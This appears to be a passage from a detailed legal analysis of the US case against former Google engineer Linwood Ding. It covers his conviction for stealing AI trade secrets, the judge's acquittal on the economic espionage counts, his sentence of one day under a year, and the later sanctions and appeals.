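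A claim of this kind has three steps. The defence must first point to facts that suggest discrimination. Prosecutors must then give a reason unrelated to race for each removal, and finally the defence must persuade the judge that those reasons are a pretext. Chhabria rejected Ding's claim on 12 June 2026, finding the prosecution's reasons credible and race-neutral, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). Such a ruling depends heavily on whether the judge believes the prosecutors, and appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge on that.

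### The attack on the verdicts

Ding's other challenge began on 19 February, when his lawyers asked Chhabria for a judgment of acquittal or a new trial. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) reports that they wrote that the jurors convicted Ding on every count but found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 alleged secrets. That leaves 15, or about 13 per cent. It is not clear why the total is 112 when prosecutors spoke of 105 documents. Perhaps some documents fell into more than one category, or the verdict form also listed each of the seven categories as a separate secret.

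The convictions could stand despite this because each count covered a whole category, and the jury could convict on a count without accepting every secret in it. Fifteen secrets across seven categories is an average of about two per category. But it is wrong to say Ding was convicted of stealing 105 trade secrets. The page count the Department of Justice published the day after the verdict does not seem to leave out the 97 unproved secrets.

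It is less clear what the jurors thought of the other 97. They may have examined each one and found the proof lacking, perhaps because of the patents or the missing labels. But three hours allows less than two minutes for each of 112 items, so they may have agreed on enough secrets to convict and left the rest undecided. According to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers later blamed the result on a prosecution whose "overambitious scope" had left gaps in the proof of essential elements. If the jurors did examine each document, their selectiveness suggests that they took the definition of a trade secret seriously and did not convict Ding simply because he had lied.

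A judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have convicted him on the evidence. A new trial is somewhat easier to obtain, because the judge can weigh the evidence himself. On 29 June Chhabria refused both on the theft counts and left the espionage counts for a later ruling. MLex reported that the "overwhelming evidence" he cited concerned Ding's intent to benefit himself and Zhisuan. The evidence that the documents were trade secrets was more mixed, and for most of the documents the prosecution did not get the finding it had asked for.

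## Whether the theft was meant to benefit the Chinese government, and the sentence

The jury convicted Ding of economic espionage as well as theft, but Judge Chhabria had doubted the espionage counts well before the trial. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the counts go to trial anyway. He threw them out sixteen months later, mainly because the evidence that Ding meant to deal with the Chinese state dated from months after the theft.

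### The ruling of June 2025

Ding had asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The judge refused on 11 June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution*, 2025). He wrote that section 1831 does not require a foreign government's sponsorship or coordination, even though its title includes the word "espionage" (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025).

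He also read "benefit" broadly, noting that under section 1831 it could be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic. A thief who expected the stolen files to bring a state laboratory prestige could therefore commit economic espionage even if the laboratory made no money from them.

Prosecutors had offered three theories of how Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. The first two were that he knew about China's AI initiatives and that he wanted to advance the country's goals for its AI industry. Chhabria doubted both, and thought it more likely that Ding wanted to benefit himself "through an opportunity PRC was providing". He warned that prosecutors would have to prove an intended or known benefit to the Chinese state, rather than to China as a country. The third theory was that Zhisuan planned to sell its services to public universities and city governments, and Chhabria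 found this enough for the charges to proceed.

At this stage, judges generally assume that an indictment's allegations are true and ask only whether they describe a crime. The ruling therefore didn't settle whether Ding had those customers in mind when he copied Google's documents.

### The evidence of state benefit

Prosecutors had plenty of evidence that Ding courted state bodies in the autumn of 2023. The table lists the documents the Department of Justice described in the superseding indictment and the meetings The Wire China reported from the trial. The last column shows the time since 17 April 2023, when the charged period ended.

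| Date in 2023 | Evidence | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| Early November | Ding reports that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, may invest 10 million yuan in his start-up | About 200 |
| The following day | He meets officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing | About 200 |
| 17 November | He circulates slides citing Chinese government policies on AI | 214 |
| 24 November | He lists state bodies as customers and prospects at the investor conference in Beijing | 221 |
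| December | He prepares an application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai | 228 or more |
| 14 December | An internal Zhisuan memo describes plans to serve government agencies and universities | 241 |

The slides are probably the weakest part of this evidence. They cited a 2017 notice from the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, that called for high-performance computing infrastructure, and rules on generative AI that encouraged innovation in chips and software. A founder looking for money has an obvious reason to tell investors that government policy favours his industry, whatever he thinks of the government.

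The talent programme comes closer to what the law requires. China sponsors such programmes to encourage researchers abroad to bring their knowledge home in return for salaries, research funds or laboratory space. In his application, Ding wrote that his product "will help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at the international level. But applicants tend to write what funders want to read, and Ding himself stood to gain from the programme.

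Ding's dealings with possible customers and partners were more concrete. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with an institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology to apply together for national and provincial research projects. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, and a think tank belonging to China's industry ministry. After the verdict, the Department of Justice said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two government-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom machine-learning chips. It did not name the entities in that statement.

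### The reasoning behind the acquittal

Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026. His reasoning, as it emerged at two hearings and in the order, can be set out in four steps:

1. A person commits economic espionage only if he intends or knows, when he steals the secret, that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent will benefit.
2. The theft that prosecutors put to the jury ended in April 2023.
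3. The evidence that Ding meant to deal with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023.
4. That evidence is too weak a basis for concluding, beyond reasonable doubt, that he already had the same intention in April.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because juries often infer what someone intended from what he did later. Chhabria called the inference in this case a "real stretch" at the June hearing, Courthouse News reported. The theft counts depended less on that inference, since Ding was already pitching a supercomputing company to investors in April 2023. Those investors were private firms, and no comparable evidence from that spring connected him with a state body.

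MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the order, in which Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that by the autumn Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

This is slightly hard to reconcile with the 2025 ruling. A university that buys a supercomputer benefits from it even if the seller cares only about the price, and Chhabria had accepted that alleging a plan to sell services to such bodies was enough. Perhaps he now thought a sale was not the kind of benefit the law meant, or he may only have been describing how little the evidence showed, even about the autumn.

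The order also contained the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* applies to the theft. The phrase fits the copying poorly, since Ding kept it up for almost a year by a method that Google's software missed. It would better fit his efforts to build a business, and Chhabria may have meant the scheme as a whole.

Under the 2025 ruling, prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended or knew about who would benefit from the theft, but not that he colluded with the Chinese government or worked for it. Law360 also described the missing element as proof that Ding had "intentionally colluded" with the Chinese government, and The Next Web wrote that prosecutors never proved he was working for China. Both descriptions make the offence sound narrower than it is.

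### The government's two replies

Prosecutors first replied that Ding had planned to work with the state all along. Casey Boome argued in June that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had "conceived of the plan he ultimately executed" as early as May 2022. At the earlier hearing, reported in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*, Boome had said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could reach that conclusion. Chhabria answered that it was "too great a leap" from Ding's dealings in November to his intentions the previous spring.

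The judge seems right about May 2022. Ding was then talking to Rongshu, which had recently received an investment from the payments company Ant Group, and Zhisuan did not exist. The prosecutors' argument is stronger for April 2023, when he wanted to build AI supercomputers in China and could have guessed that state-owned companies and public universities would be among the buyers. Section 1831 covers knowledge as well as intent, so prosecutors did not need to show that he wanted the state to benefit. But if it were enough to know in general that the state might be a customer, almost anyone who stole secrets for a Chinese computing company would be guilty of economic espionage, and that offence would differ little from theft of trade secrets.

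The prosecution's second reply relied on Ding's download of the files from his personal account to his own computer in December 2023. By then he was preparing the talent application and dealing with state bodies, so the timing would no longer be a problem if the download was part of the crime. In May, Roland Chang, another prosecutor, called the uploads and the download "two separate instances of the same crime". In June, his colleague Molly Priedeman instead described them as different means of committing one crime, with the same secrets and the same goal.

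Chhabria accepted that each upload could be a separate theft, because each contained different information, but did not understand how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be another. He also said prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. In closing arguments they had described copying that ended in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government, and every count in the superseding indictment also ended that month. Grant Fondo, for the defence, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with "a few sentences".

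The second answer is stronger, because a jury can't convict someone of a theft that prosecutors did not ask it to consider, however good the evidence.

### Two variations on the case

If prosecutors had charged the December download from the start, they could have shown that Ding's interest in state customers and his handling of the files coincided almost to the week. They would still have had to persuade Chhabria that the download was a separate crime. The law gives some support for that view, because it covers downloading a secret without authorisation and possessing one while knowing that it was stolen, as well as taking it. Chhabria's objection fits the taking better than the other two. But it has a practical basis, since treating every transfer between devices as a new offence would mean that a thief could commit another by backing up his laptop.

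Prosecutors would also have had to address the remark about making money off the Chinese government. Even with the dates in their favour, they might have lost if Chhabria thought Ding saw the state only as a customer. Their case would have been much stronger if Ding had sent the files to a state body in December, because that would have been a new disclosure to a new recipient and would have left little doubt about whom he meant to benefit.

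An espionage conviction would probably have survived if the recruiter had introduced Ding to a state-run laboratory instead of Rongshu in May 2022, and Ding had started uploading files while discussing a job there. A laboratory that the government controls is a foreign instrumentality, and Ding would have intended to benefit it when he stole the files. The laboratory would not have had to request or receive the documents. Ding could have been guilty even if he cared only about his salary, as long as he knew that the theft would benefit his new employer.

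### The sentence

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding for the seven thefts to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Miller gave the fine as $2,500, so one of the two figures presumably has an extra or missing zero.

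Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of prison terms but do not bind them. For theft, the range depends heavily on the owner's loss, which judges generally measure as the loss the thief caused or the loss he intended, whichever is greater. If Chhabria had counted the millions of dollars Google spent on design as the intended loss, the recommended range could have risen to several years.

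The defence argued that the sentencing range was zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that Ding intended any financial harm. It asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, MLex reported. Prosecutors relied on intended loss, and Ding's lawyers responded by citing the judge's finding that he had built nothing with the documents.

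Ding's lawyers seem to have persuaded Chhabria on the guideline range but not on the sentence. *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026) reports that he considered zero to six months too low for the seriousness of the crime and imposed almost twice the recommended maximum. The $189,000 in restitution most likely covers some of what Google spent helping the criminal investigation. Courts can order a thief to repay some of those costs, and the guidelines don't count them as loss, so the restitution would be consistent with a finding of little or no loss.

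The acquittal also affected sentencing. The guidelines raise the range to at least 15 to 21 months for a person with no criminal record who steals a trade secret knowing or intending that a foreign government will benefit. Had the espionage convictions stood, Ding's lawyers could hardly have argued for home confinement on the basis of a range that started at zero.

The sentence is probably one day short of a year because of immigration law. For a non-citizen, a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more counts as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Ding is a Chinese national who was close to obtaining permanent residence in 2020. He could spend longer in prison than if Chhabria had sentenced him to a year and a day, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year. With full credit, someone sentenced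 to a year and a day serves about ten months.

Two other California cases give some idea of the usual range of sentences. Peter Kisang Kim took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He received eight months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Kim made more use of what he took than Ding did, but he pleaded guilty, which normally earns a shorter sentence. Chenguang Gong received 46 months and a $100,000 fine for stealing technology that the US government uses to detect nuclear missile launches, according to the department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Ding's sentence is much closer to Kim's, which makes sense because the espionage counts were gone and the case concerned commercial secrets.

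### Criticism of the charge and of the sentence

Critics of the espionage charge can argue that prosecutors turned an ordinary theft into a national security case because the start-up was Chinese. Prosecutors added the charge eleven months after the first indictment, and all the documents they cited for it dated from after the thefts. After the verdict, an FBI official said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", which went well beyond the evidence. Because of the charge, jurors also heard about talent programmes and Chinese policy, which they would hardly have needed to hear about in a plain theft case. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign government. In the prosecutors' defence, Ding was courting state bodies, and the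 jury accepted their account of why.

Chhabria's sentence can be criticized as too harsh or too light. Ding's lawyers could object that he got almost double the recommended maximum for stealing documents that nobody ever used. Anyone who thinks the sentence too light can point out that when Google began asking questions, Ding signed a false affidavit, booked a one-way flight and downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. A year in prison may also not deter an engineer who hopes to make millions from a start-up, especially when Google came so close to missing the theft. It seems reasonable to base Ding's punishment mainly on what he did and intended, but the loss was small partly because of luck, since Google received its tip nine days before his flight.

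### Sanctions and appeals

In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The legal basis was most likely the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions on foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, benefit from or support significant thefts of American trade secrets. The department's finding against Zhisuan covered theft on or after 5 January 2023, the day that act became law.

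The State Department had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian national, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions under the act do not require a criminal conviction or an intent to benefit a foreign state, so the acquittal did not rule them out. But the theft must pose, or be reasonably likely to pose, a significant threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. That standard is hard to meet here because no one has shown that Ding passed the documents to anyone else.

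Ding was appealing his conviction when the department announced the sanctions, MLex reported. Because he was acquitted of the espionage counts, his appeal concerns the seven thefts. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal that follows a guilty verdict, but on the day of the ruling the Justice Department had not said whether it would. If it appealed and won, the court could restore the jury's espionage verdicts without a second trial, and Ding would be resentenced under the higher range.
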